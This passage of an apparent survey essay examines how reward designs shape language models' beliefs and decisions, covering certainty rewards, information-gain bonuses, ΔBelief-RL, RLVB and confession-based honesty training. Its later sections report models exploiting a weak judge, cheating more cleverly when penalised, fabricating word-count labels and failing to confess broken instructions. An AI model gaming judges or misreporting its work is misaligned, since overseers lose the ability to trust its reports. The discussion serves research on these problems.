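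An uncertainty penalty acts on choices more directly than on beliefs. In the dose example, changing $\lambda$ changes the ranking of the replies but not the ten scores. The uncertainty is also in the reward models' predictions of what people would approve of, not in the policy's beliefs about the right dose. The policy may still learn something about facts, because it has to recognise the kinds of claim on which the reward models' scores differ. But it can get the higher reward by avoiding those claims, without learning which are true.

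Avoiding unfamiliar actions is often sensible in offline RL, where the agent cannot gather new evidence, but less so when the agent can try them and learn from the results. For example, a doctor who always avoided a new drug would never learn whether it was better.

### Paying for confidence

Some methods reward a language model for its own certainty, which sounds like an uncertainty penalty but has a very different effect. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced one called Intuitor, which needs no answer key. At each token, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating every word in the vocabulary as equally likely:

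$$c=-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p(v)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $p(v)$ is the probability of word $v$. The reward is the average of $c$ over the response. With a vocabulary of two words, a 50/50 split gives 0 and a 90/10 split gives 0.51. The score is the same whichever word gets the 90%, so a confident mistake gets the same reward as an equally confident right answer.

Rewarding certainty can improve accuracy for a while. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), certainty is a useful signal if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and tends to be more confident when it is right. But training on certainty can destroy the correlation between certainty and accuracy. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics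 with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's average certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy fell from 73% to zero.

They also built a small example in which this must happen. A model begins its answer in one of three ways, with probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and only the 19% opening is correct. The model is more certain of its next word after the correct opening than after the common one, and most certain after the rare one. Training for certainty first shifts probability from the common opening to the correct one, which reaches about 52%. Probability then shifts to the rare opening, and the chance of a correct answer falls towards zero while certainty keeps rising.

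The Intuitor paper had reported collapse only when training maximised certainty directly, and found that using certainty to compare sampled responses was stable. Lu and colleagues saw collapse with the comparison method too. *Two is better than one* (2026) also attributes collapse mainly to the unchecked pursuit of confident outputs, and combines certainty with agreement between sampled answers to prevent it.

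Lu and colleagues' own remedy rewards a response only if it is more certain than at least three-quarters of the others. One response counts as more certain than another if it is ahead in at least eight of ten bands of tokens, ordered from most to least certain. Training with this reward for 115 steps raised the Qwen model's average accuracy on twelve benchmarks from 39.2% to 45.3%. The reward still does not depend on whether an answer is correct, and Lu and colleagues do not prove that it would stay stable in longer training.

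If a model is rewarded for certainty whether or not its answer is right, its best strategy is to become certain of some answer, even a wrong one. A proper scoring rule avoids this because greater confidence increases the reward only when the answer is right.

### What an observation is worth

In an ordinary decision problem, evidence has value only if it leads to better choices. In the Tiger game, for example, listening once before opening a door raises the expected reward from −45 to −7.5, including the 1-point penalty for listening.

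Now suppose the agent has three more reports of "left" than of "right", and it must open a door after one more report. "Left" will then lead by two or four, and the agent will open the right-hand door either way. The extra report cannot change the choice, so it has no value.

Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, describes the restriction behind this. In an ordinary POMDP, the expected immediate reward is an average over the possible hidden states, weighted by the belief state $b$:

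$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$$

In a ρ-POMDP, which Araya-López and colleagues introduced in 2010, the reward $\rho$ can be any function of the belief state. For example, it can increase with the belief's distance from uniform. With two doors, one such reward is 0 when the agent gives each door 50%, 0.94 when it gives one door 97%, and 1 when it is certain. A reward averaged over states cannot do this, because if it is 1 when the agent is certain of either door, it must also be 1 at 50%.

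Such a reward suits tasks where the goal is to gain information. Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*, give the example of a robot that has to work out where it is but doesn't need to reach a destination. Reversing the sign rewards uncertainty instead. Molloy notes that this is useful in privacy and covert operations, where the aim is to keep an observer uncertain.

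### Eight possible answers

The most common reward of this kind is information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about a hidden variable. Researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(b)=-\sum_y b(y)\ln b(y)$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If there are eight equally likely answers, the entropy is $\ln 8\approx2.08$ nats.

A question that splits the answers in half always leaves four, with an entropy of 1.39 nats, so it gains 0.69. Guessing one answer is right one time in eight, which gains all 2.08 nats. The other seven times it leaves seven answers and gains only 0.13. On average, the guess gains

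$$\tfrac18(2.08)+\tfrac78(0.13)\approx0.38$$

Three halving questions always identify the answer. Guessing answers one at a time takes 4.4 questions on average to do the same.

Information gain also predicts success in less structured games. In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) had language models identify a hidden object by asking open-ended questions. They measured information gain but did not reward it. An information gain one standard deviation higher was associated with games that were 43% shorter. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that training a model to gain more information would shorten its games.

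### A bonus with a fixed weight

Designers who add information gain to a reward must decide how much reward to give for each nat of information. Active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, seems to supply the answer. In this theory, agents choose actions to minimise expected free energy. This quantity combines how far the agent expects outcomes to fall short of its preferences with how little it expects to learn.

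Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, prove that minimising this quantity is the same as solving a ρ-POMDP in which each nat of expected information gain is worth one point. For an agent that can pay to observe before making a final choice, the value of observation $k$ is

$$V(\text{observe}_k)=-c_k+I_k(b)+\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}V(a',b')\right]$$

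Here $c_k$ is the cost of the observation, $I_k(b)$ is its expected information gain, and the last term is the value of continuing from the new belief state $b'$. Without $I_k(b)$, this is the ordinary value of an observation. The proof assumes a limited number of steps, no discounting, and observations that leave the hidden state unchanged. It therefore covers a medical scan but not a test that uses up the sample.

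The weight of 1 depends on how the designer measures reward. If we multiplied every reward and penalty by ten, an ordinary agent would behave as before, but information would count for a tenth as much relative to everything else. Cooper and Velasquez put their rewards directly into the formula, so their proof shows that the two methods are equivalent, but not that a nat of information should be worth one point of reward.

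In one of their experiments with the bonus, an agent chooses between two tests, each 80% accurate, before diagnosing one of four conditions. The reward is 10 for a correct diagnosis, −50 for a wrong one and −1 for each test.

| Points per nat | Right diagnoses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | −2.37 |
| 1 | 97.1% | −1.50 |
| 100 | 99.3% | −3.63 |

The last agent ran about 13 tests per patient, which cost more than the extra accuracy was worth. An agent that ignored reward did even worse, choosing doors at random in the Tiger game.

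The bonus raised average reward only because these agents planned just a few steps ahead. An agent that could plan to the end would already value every test correctly, so no bonus could increase its ordinary reward. In the Tiger game, where six steps of planning were enough, agents succeeded 99.5% of the time with or without the bonus. Across 100 random two-state problems, a weight of 1 was close to the best weight in only 32% of cases when agents planned three steps ahead, and in fewer when they planned less far ahead.

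All these agents calculated their beliefs with Bayes' rule, using the correct probabilities, so the bonus could improve their beliefs only by changing what evidence they collected, not how they interpreted it.

### The agent that watches static

Rewards for curiosity can fail in a well-known way. Suppose an agent gets more reward when an observation surprises it, on the theory that surprising things are worth learning about. If the agent finds a television showing random static, it can watch forever, because it never learns to predict the next frame.

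We can measure surprise as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. In the example with eight answers, the result of an unrelated fair coin flip is as surprising as the reply to a question that rules out half the answers, but the agent learns nothing about the answer from it.

| Action | Average surprise | Average information gain about the answer |
|---|---|---|
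| Ask a halving question | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Guess one answer | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Flip a coin | 0.69 | 0 |

Surprise and information gain are equal for the two questions because the replies contain no noise. They differ once chance affects what the agent observes. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* that, for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, expected information gain is never negative and is zero exactly when the observation is independent of the variable in question.

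So the designer has to choose carefully what the agent is rewarded for learning about. Rewarding information gain about "the state of the world" doesn't stop the agent from watching static if that state includes the next frame, because every frame then resolves a new uncertainty. Rewarding information gain about the answer to a question avoids this problem. Rewarding information gain about the rules of the environment does too, because after a thousand flips of a fair coin, the agent knows that the coin is fair and has almost nothing more to learn from it. These rewards still fail if the agent wrongly believes that the static carries a message, because it will then keep updating its beliefs on noise.

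### Rewarding a language model's progress

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber et al., 2026) uses a language model's own probabilities to reward it for asking good questions. The method, ΔBelief-RL, trains the model to play 20 Questions, in which it can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. A reward for winning gives little guidance because every question in a long game gets the same credit, whether or not it was useful.

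After each turn, the method measures the probability $b_t$ that the model gives to the true secret word, and calculates

$$\Delta\text{Belief}_t=\log b_t-\log b_{t-1}$$

In the eight-answer game, a halving question raises the true answer's probability from 1/8 to 1/4, so the natural log of that probability always rises by 0.69. A wrong guess raises the probability to 1/7, a log change of 0.13, and a right guess raises it to 1, a log change of 2.08. These figures are the same as before. For a player with correct probabilities, the average log change equals the expected information gain.

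The probabilities language models assign are not correct, so Auzina and colleagues first checked that the signal was useful. They had models generate eight possible questions at each turn, then picked the one whose reply most increased the probability of the secret word. This raised the success rate of all three models they tried.

They then trained two Qwen models on 1,000 secret words and tested them on 433 others. Both models had first learned the game's format from examples.

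| Training | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| RL with a reward for the outcome | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 670 billion parameters and no special training for the game, succeeded 14.4% of the time.

The improvement carried over to other tasks. In a murder mystery with five suspects, the larger ΔBelief model's success rate was 28.5 percentage points higher than the outcome-trained model's, and in simulated customer service it was 11 points higher. In one sample game, the models had to identify the city of Ujjain. The outcome-trained model went through Indian states one at a time and needed 16 questions, while the ΔBelief model asked whether the city was a religious centre and needed 9. The models received no bonus during these tests, so the results are good evidence of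 a lasting disposition to seek useful information, which is an epistemic virtue in Sosa's sense.

It is less clear that the training improved how the models form beliefs. In the larger model, the probability of the secret word rose faster over a game after ΔBelief-RL than after outcome training. The model may have asked better questions or inferred more from each reply. Giving the same transcript to both trained versions would distinguish these explanations. The smaller model asked better questions after ΔBelief-RL, with a success rate 8 points higher than after outcome training, but the probability of the secret word rose at about the same rate under both.

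The method needs the true answer during training, because $b_t$ is the probability of that answer. This adds no requirement in a guessing game, where the outcome reward needs the answer too. But the method can't be used on open questions whose answer nobody knows, and Auzina and colleagues warn that a single reference answer may be a poor guide when several answers would be acceptable.

### Losing confidence and regaining it

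The changes in belief over a whole game add up to the net progress:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log b_t-\log b_{t-1}\right)=\log b_T-\log b_0$$

Suppose the probability of the secret word goes from 12.5% to 50%, back to 12.5%, and up to 50% again. The changes in log probability are +1.39, −1.39 and +1.39. They sum to 1.39, the same as going straight to 50%, so the detour adds no reward.

Auzina and colleagues do not use this sum. They set negative changes to zero, which gives a per-turn reward of

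$$r_t=r_{\text{outcome}}+\lambda\max(\Delta\text{Belief}_t,0)+r_{\text{penalty}}$$

The same game now has a total belief change of 2.77, twice that of the direct route. In principle, an agent could therefore earn more reward by losing confidence and regaining it, though Auzina and colleagues do not report any model doing so. They clipped the negative changes because large negative values otherwise dominated the outcome reward and the models learned less.

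Several features of the training discourage the detour. With $\lambda=0.1$, the second recovery adds 0.14 to the total reward, while the two extra turns subtract 0.05 each. Winning adds 2, repeating a question subtracts 1 and asking an invalid question subtracts 5. The algorithm also compares each turn's reward with the rewards at the same turn of other games, so the belief bonus goes only to the question that regained confidence, not to the one that lost it.

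A larger swing would give a stronger incentive to take this kind of detour. Single changes in the raw signal ranged from about −22 to +24, and recovering 10 would add 1 to the reward, half as much as winning does. The weight $\lambda$ therefore has to stay small. Training collapsed when Auzina and colleagues set it to 0.5 or more, though they do not say that such detours were the cause.

### Rewarding a useful search

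Hu and colleagues apply the same idea to models that search for documents before answering. Because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, they estimate its beliefs by sampling twelve answers and grouping those that imply each other, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein". The model's belief in an answer is the total probability of its group. They compare these beliefs with and without the retrieved documents.

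A reward for lower entropy would be risky here, because a misleading document can make a model confidently wrong. Suppose the model gives four answers a probability of 25% each, then reads a document that raises a wrong answer to 97% and lowers the other three, including the right one, to 1% each. Entropy falls by 1.22 nats, which would count as a large gain. Hutson and colleagues' main measure, the size of the change in belief, would also be 1.22 nats, even though the log probability of the right answer falls by 3.22 nats.

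Hu and colleagues therefore reward the change in the log probability of the right answer, as ΔBelief-RL does, so their method also needs an answer key in training. The full reward is 1 for a correct final answer plus a weight, $\lambda$, times the average gain from the model's searches.

With the bonus weighted at 0.6, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 34.6% of questions correctly on average across seven datasets, compared with 29.9% without the bonus. That difference probably overstates the benefit, because 0.6 was the best of five weights. The other four gave between 30.4% and 32.7%, with no steady trend. Still, the bonus probably helped, because all five weights gave higher accuracy than training without it. Unlike Ye and colleagues' work on forecasting, the study does not separate better searching from better use of the search results.

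One of their examples shows why it is hard to measure the value of a single search. The question asks where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed. One document identifies the band as Buzzcocks, and another says that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. Together, the two documents raised the log probability of the right answer by more than the sum of their separate effects. A bonus calculated for each document alone would undervalue the search that found the band's name, because that search is useful mainly for making the next one possible. The reward for a correct final answer partly corrects this, since it applies to every search that led to the answer.

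## Does rewarding well-supported decisions improve beliefs or only their use?

An agent that asks good questions still has to decide when it knows enough to answer. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* introduces reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB) to train this decision. RLVB rewards an agent for answering when the evidence is sufficient and for continuing to look when it isn't, whether or not the answer is right. The agent also writes down its beliefs before each action, so the experiments can show whether this reward improves those beliefs or only how the agent uses them.

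### A guess between two cups

In one of the training games, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. On each turn, the agent writes which cups are still possible, then either lifts a cup or gives its answer. Suppose it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, which is under cup 4. From what the agent has seen, the cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4.

| What the agent writes and does | Reward for the outcome | Judge that sees the hidden answer | Reward from the posterior |
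|---|---|---|---|
| "Cups 2, 4", lifts cup 2 | Depends on its later answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Cups 2, 4", answers cup 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −7.42 |
| "Cup 4", answers cup 4 | 1 | 1 | −7.42 |

The outcome reward gives a lucky guess full marks. The judge, a language model given the cylinder's location, scores the share of the agent's claims that are true. It gives 1 to the agent that ruled out cup 2 without enough evidence and 0.5 to the one that described the evidence correctly. If the cylinder were under cup 2, the guess would score 0 on both measures. The last column would stay the same, because it depends only on what the agent has seen.

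Over many games, the outcome reward favours lifting one more cup before answering, because that reveals the answer, while guessing between two cups is right only half the time. But the signal from any single game is noisy, because a lucky guess reinforces every step before it and an unlucky one counts against a careful search. The judge's score is flawed even on average. Naming only cup 4 scores 1 in half of games, so it averages 0.5, the same as naming both cups. If cup 4 had a 60% chance, naming it alone would average 0.6, while naming both would still score 0.5.

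A proper scoring rule would correct this on average. Under the Brier score, stating 50% for cup 4 scores −0.25 wherever the cylinder is, while stating 100% scores 0 or −1, an average of −0.5. But the overconfident report still scores higher whenever it is right. Computing the score from the posterior gives the average directly, so the score no longer depends on luck.

### How the reward works

The agent trains in a simulator that knows the rules linking each possible hidden answer to what the agent would see. Training repeats four steps:

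1. The simulator lists every possible answer and removes those that conflict with the agent's observations. The observations in these games contain no noise, so the remaining possibilities, weighted by their starting probabilities, form the exact posterior.
2. A program called the teacher uses the posterior to value each action. The value of answering is the logarithm of the chance of being right, and the value of looking further is the average value of the position it leads to. Each extra step costs a small discount.
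3. The teacher turns these values into probabilities of choosing each action. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to the agent's action.
4. The agent samples 32 or more versions of the same turn, and training makes those that score above average more likely.

In the cups game, answering now has a value of ln 0.5, or −0.69. Lifting another cup has a value of ln 0.98, or −0.02, because it settles the question but takes one step. The teacher divides the difference by 0.1, which makes its preference very strong, so the guess loses about 6.73. It loses another 0.69 because the teacher would have to choose between two equally good answers, which brings its score to −7.42. In most of the games, a step that brings no evidence loses only about 0.2, so the reward penalizes answering too early much more than delaying.

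Training can change the agent's statement of belief even though that statement is never scored, just as it changed the unscored reasoning about loan applicants.

### Better decisions, much the same beliefs

The researchers trained three models that take images and text, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on new rounds of the training games, picture puzzles seen through a small moving window, and tasks in simulated kitchens. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and test, on average from 25.6% to 42.7%, or 17.1 percentage points. Asking the untrained models to write down their beliefs had already added 3.8 points. Training on the outcome alone lowered accuracy by 1.0 or 5.1 points, depending on the algorithm, and adding the judge to an outcome reward produced a gain of 7.9 points.

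This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding evidence instead of truth. RLVB also compared many versions of the same turn, while the other methods sampled whole games, so it gave the agent more precise feedback about each decision.

Training most clearly changed when the agents answered. Before training, depending on the model and task, they answered on 3 to 68% of turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own statements still listed several answers. After training, they did so on 0.1 to 2.2% of such turns. Asking an untrained agent to check its first answer was a poor substitute for training. It raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points in the kitchens but changed it by at most 2 points elsewhere.

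The researchers measured how much of the gain came from answering with more evidence and how much from answering more accurately with the same evidence.

| Test | Gain from more evidence | Gain with the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | +26.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Picture puzzles | +15.8 points | −2.8 points |
| Kitchen tasks | +31.8 points | +0.3 points |

The agents had learned to wait, but not to interpret what they saw more accurately. In the training games, the share of turns on which the agent listed exactly the answers still possible fell for two of the three models. It rose from 48% to 60% for the third, because that model wrote fewer unreadable statements. On the picture puzzles, this share fell for all three. The agents' steps were also no more informative. In the training games, the first step raised the probability of the correct answer by 15.6 points before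 training and 14.8 points after it.

These averages don't show one improvement in the stated beliefs, because the trained agents played longer and met situations that the untrained ones rarely reached. In situations that both reached, the trained agents less often ruled out answers too early. For one 4-billion-parameter model on the tabletop games, which include the cups, the share of statements that named a single answer too early fell from 30% to 5%. When the evidence did settle the answer, the share naming a single answer stayed at 54%, so the model had not simply become more cautious. Still, the researchers attribute 53 to 83% of the fall in early answers on the tabletop games, and nearly all of it on the picture puzzles, to agents acting on their stated beliefs, so training mainly tied decisions to beliefs the agents already had.

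In a further experiment, the researchers added a direct reward for the 4-billion-parameter model's statements. Its statements in the training games were then exactly right on 57% of turns, up from 39%. The accuracy of its decisions hardly changed in those games and fell from 55.5% to 45.8% in the kitchens. When the researchers rewarded only the statements, decision accuracy in the training games was the same as before training. A model can therefore learn to state better beliefs without making better decisions, and its decisions can improve even if its stated beliefs don't consistently do so. The researchers did not probe the models' activations, so RLVB may have changed internal representations in ways that the statements don't show.

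### Evidence against a strong prior

The agent in the cups game has no reason to favour one cup, but acting on evidence is harder when earlier training has taught a habit that the evidence contradicts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a text game where a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In 5% of games, however, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open the chest. When the key fails, the player cannot tell whether this was bad luck or a changed lock.

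They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a Bayesian agent, which switched tools with a probability equal to its belief that the lock had changed. They then used RL to reward the models for escaping the room in time. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice if the probability that the lock has changed is above 44%.

| Failures of the key | Probability of a changed lock | Chose the hammer before RL | Chose the hammer after RL |
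|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

In both cases, RL made the models pick the better option more often, which moved their choices away from the correct probabilities. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that RL "does not make the model a better Bayesian". But they measured the models' choices rather than their reported beliefs. Those choices matched the posterior before RL only because the models had learned to copy a player who chose at random in proportion to its belief, and the reward does not encourage them to keep doing that. The models' internal estimates may have stayed the same while RL taught them to act on them more decisively, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not look inside the models to check.

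The prior persisted when the training games rarely showed the right switch. When the hammer appeared in only one of every 232 decisions after two failures, none of the 30 runs learned to switch, and RL made switching even rarer. A group of attempts at the same puzzle can teach switching only if the model switches and wins in at least one of them. Before RL began, the researchers estimated how many such groups each run would contain. One run in ten learned to switch with about 10 groups, half did with about 35, and nine in ten did with about 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before.

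This count explains why larger groups did worse. Given the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. The larger groups covered only 400 puzzles, about 20 of which had a changed lock, so the hammer could do better in at most about 20 groups. When the researchers presented the same 400 puzzles eight times each, all 10 runs learned to switch.

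In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle tested or for none, which suggests that it learned a general rule. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. So RL can make a model follow evidence over a strong habit if the model already does so successfully often enough. The threshold of 35 groups applies to this game and training method, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters.

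RLVB also reinforces only turns that the agent itself produces. Early in training, though, the teacher chooses about half of the moves and some games start with random steps, so the agent practises in situations it would seldom reach alone.

### Copying a Bayesian reasoner

Imitation doesn't depend on rare successes, because the training examples already show the right behaviour. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models to copy a program that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the program recommends one of three flights, receives the user's preferred choice, and updates its beliefs about how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without such training often rely on simple assumptions, such as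 that everyone wants the cheapest option.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined two versions of a 9-billion-parameter model from this work. One had learned to copy the program's recommendations and the other to predict the user's actual choices. Neither was trained with rewards, but the comparison is again between a signal based on evidence and one based on truth. The program's recommendation depends only on what the user has revealed so far, whereas in an early round the user may choose a flight for a reason not yet revealed.

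The researchers used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user's preferences. They then applied the program's formula to those beliefs to see what each model could have recommended if it had used them perfectly.

| The model learned from | Its agreement with the program | Agreement when the formula used its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The program's recommendations | 84% | 86% |
| The user's actual choices | 69% | 78% |

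The model that copied the program had better beliefs and used nearly all of what the probes could find, while the other model left more unused. The gap between them is 15 points, and it shrinks to 8 when the formula makes full use of both models' beliefs. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from the beliefs and half from their use.

Interventions supported this. Tsvilodub and colleagues altered each model's activations to insert a different belief, such as that the user cares strongly about price, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The model that copied the program scored 77% on this test and the other scored 52%, where 50% is chance. Inserting the first model's beliefs into the second raised the second's score only to 61%, so better beliefs alone did not bring it level with the first. Unlike RLVB, Bayesian teaching has direct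 evidence that it changes a model's internal beliefs as well as how the model uses them.

In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) also taught a model to choose its questions. They trained it on the games of a Bayesian teacher that always asked the question with the highest expected information gain. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model decoded 93% of the sets of hidden logic circuits, up from none, and its average number of attempts in a word-guessing game fell from 32 to 3.4.

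In this study, training the model to write the teacher's beliefs improved its decisions. Models that copied only the teacher's questions and answers picked a user's favourite film 8.5% of the time, while those that also wrote out the teacher's beliefs did so 34.5% of the time. The first group asked useful questions but could not work out the answer from the replies, and writing out the beliefs gave the second group the calculation it needed. In the cups game, by contrast, a correct statement of belief already shows whether to answer, and the untrained agents' main failing was ignoring it.

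The studies disagree about transfer. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can generalise the skill to new domains, including other kinds of recommendation and online shopping. Li and colleagues trained models on two of their three tasks and tested them on the third. Whichever task they left out, the trained model did no better on it than the original model. One explanation is that recommending flights and recommending products both involve inferring how much a user values each feature. Li and colleagues' tasks, which involve circuits, films and word games, share little beyond the need to gather information, so each requires its own procedure for updating beliefs. A rule about when to stop looking is simpler, which may be why RLVB's gains carried over to unfamiliar puzzles and kitchens even though its agents did not learn to choose better steps.

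### What the simulator has to know

RLVB and Bayesian teaching both require someone to specify the possible answers and how likely each observation would be if a given answer were true. This is easy for four cups and still possible for a Minesweeper board of 36 squares with six mines, which has 1,947,792 arrangements. The teacher needs shortcuts to plan on a board that size, though. For an open-ended question about history or medicine, nobody can list every possibility or state the exact probabilities.

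Developers could estimate the posterior instead, as Yamin and colleagues did for heart disease, but any errors in the estimate would then affect the reward. If the estimate left out an important feature of the patients, an agent could learn to stop investigating too soon and still earn full reward.

The kitchen tasks partly get around this, because they have no computable posterior. The agents trained only on the games but still gained 14 to 33 points in the kitchens, so a model may need the simulator only while it learns. However, the kitchens had clear goals and useful things to inspect, which makes them easier than most open-ended questions. The agents also stated their beliefs only as lists of possible answers, so they could not express that one answer was much more likely than another, as evidence outside games often suggests.

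### Is acting on one's beliefs a virtue?

An agent that answers "cup 4" after writing that cups 2 and 4 are both possible is acting against its own judgement. Philosophers call this akrasia when people do it, and RLVB largely eliminated it in the agents. But acting on a belief serves knowledge only if the belief is good. On the tabletop games, once a trained agent's statements named a single answer, it gave that answer about 79% of the time, whether or not the evidence had settled the question. Across all the tests, wrong answers given despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of episodes to 10–15%, partly because the agents reached sufficient evidence more often. On the tabletop games, the model that read the scenes best was right in 87% of the answers it gave with sufficient evidence, compared with 56% and 52% for the other two.

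The disposition to withhold an answer until the evidence is sufficient has a better claim to be an epistemic virtue, at least in Sosa's reliabilist sense. It persisted on unfamiliar tasks where the agents received no reward, and it led to more correct answers. But the agents did not learn to recognise when further searching was pointless. After training, they left 19% of the training games unanswered, up from 7% before, and almost all of these were Minesweeper games. In more than half of the Minesweeper games that one model left unanswered, its last ten turns had added no evidence. The reward did little to discourage this because it deducted only a small amount for each useless step.

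## Does rewarding honesty produce honesty or skill at satisfying the judge?

RLVB could reward an agent for respecting the evidence because a simulator calculated what the evidence supported. No simulator can calculate whether a chatbot's account of its own work is honest, so developers often give that job to another language model, called the judge. An honesty bonus from a judge has the same weakness as approval from a human rater, because the chatbot receives it for any report the judge accepts. According to the regress objection, adding a second judge to check the first doesn't remove this weakness, because the chatbot can then learn what the second judge accepts.

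When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, according to RLHF co-inventor Christiano (2026) in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

### What the judge can check

Suppose a coding agent has skipped a test and must report whether it ran it. The judge accepts a true report with probability $a_T$ and a false one with probability $a_F$, and an accepted report earns 1. Honesty then has the higher expected reward only if

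$$a_T>a_F$$

If the judge can read a log of every command the agent ran, $a_T$ is close to 1 and $a_F$ is close to 0, so the agent gains nothing by lying. This ends the regress, because the log shows what the agent did and the judge only has to read it. Proper scoring rules for forecasts also end it, because they score each forecast against what actually happened.

Now suppose the agent must say why it chose one method over another. The log doesn't record the reason, so the judge may accept a fluent invented reason as often as the true one. Then $a_T$ and $a_F$ are about equal, and the reward gives the agent no incentive to be honest. If the judge also has a mistaken idea of what a good reason sounds like, $a_F$ can exceed $a_T$, and the reward favours the invented reason.

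Honesty training could still work despite this objection. If true reports always score higher in training, the reward favours a habit of telling the truth as strongly as a habit of pleasing the judge, which is Turner's point about selection for reward. What the model does when the judge can't check depends on which habit it learned.

### A confession that costs nothing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make honesty the better strategy by scoring it separately. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of these uncertainties.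 The score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

Suppose the coding agent's false claim about the test has fooled the judge and earned 1 point. If a single score covered everything the agent wrote, owning up could cost it that point. With confessions, the agent keeps the point and can earn another by admitting what it did. (The same network writes both outputs, so training on confessions could still change the answers indirectly, as training on loan decisions changed the reasoning before them.)

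In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a chef's letter in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model decides that exact counts are hard to guarantee, writes sentences of roughly the right length, and puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each. The first sentence, labelled 12, has 11 words. The model reports in its confession that it did not meet the requirement despite the labels.

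OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and other misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. If that is a share of all responses, as OpenAI's wording suggests, the proportion of misbehaviour that the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That proportion would be about one in 18 if the model misbehaved in 80% of responses, and more than one in five if it misbehaved in 20%.

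Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model that wrongly believes its sentence has 12 words will report success, and rewarding candour can't make it disclose an error it hasn't noticed. The method therefore changes what the model is disposed to assert, but other training is needed to make it more accurate about its own work.

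### Is the truth easier to tell?

OpenAI says the method works because a true account, backed by evidence, is usually easier to produce than a coherent false one that the judge will accept. The judge doesn't need an answer key showing which instructions the model followed, as long as lies are harder to get past it than the truth.

To test this, OpenAI used a weaker model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit this weak judge, which gave its answers rising scores for accuracy while a stronger evaluator's scores fell. But its confessions improved over the same period, and by the end it confessed nearly 100% of the time when it had broken an instruction.

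This is good evidence against the strongest reading of the regress objection, on which a judge that can be fooled will be fooled about everything. The same judge accepted bad answers, yet its rewards still led the model to admit to them. But a model that always confessed would also reach 100%, even if half its confessions were false, and a weak judge might well reward admissions of failure because they sound candid. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the model confessed after following the instructions. Members of the team have said that false confessions became slightly more common on some of their other tests.

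The explanation also fits some lies better than others. A model that invents a test run has to invent the output too, but it can leave an awkward instruction off the list without making anything up. The judge can catch that omission if the instruction is in the prompt, but it is much less likely to catch the model hiding a doubt that it never wrote down.

### Was there any dishonesty to remove?

An Anthropic researcher who works on similar methods suspects that this training made GPT-5 Thinking's confessions more thorough without making the model more honest. The model already confessed fairly well before training, and when OpenAI's researchers went through its failures, they found no deliberate omissions either before or after training. The judge also tended to rate longer confessions higher.

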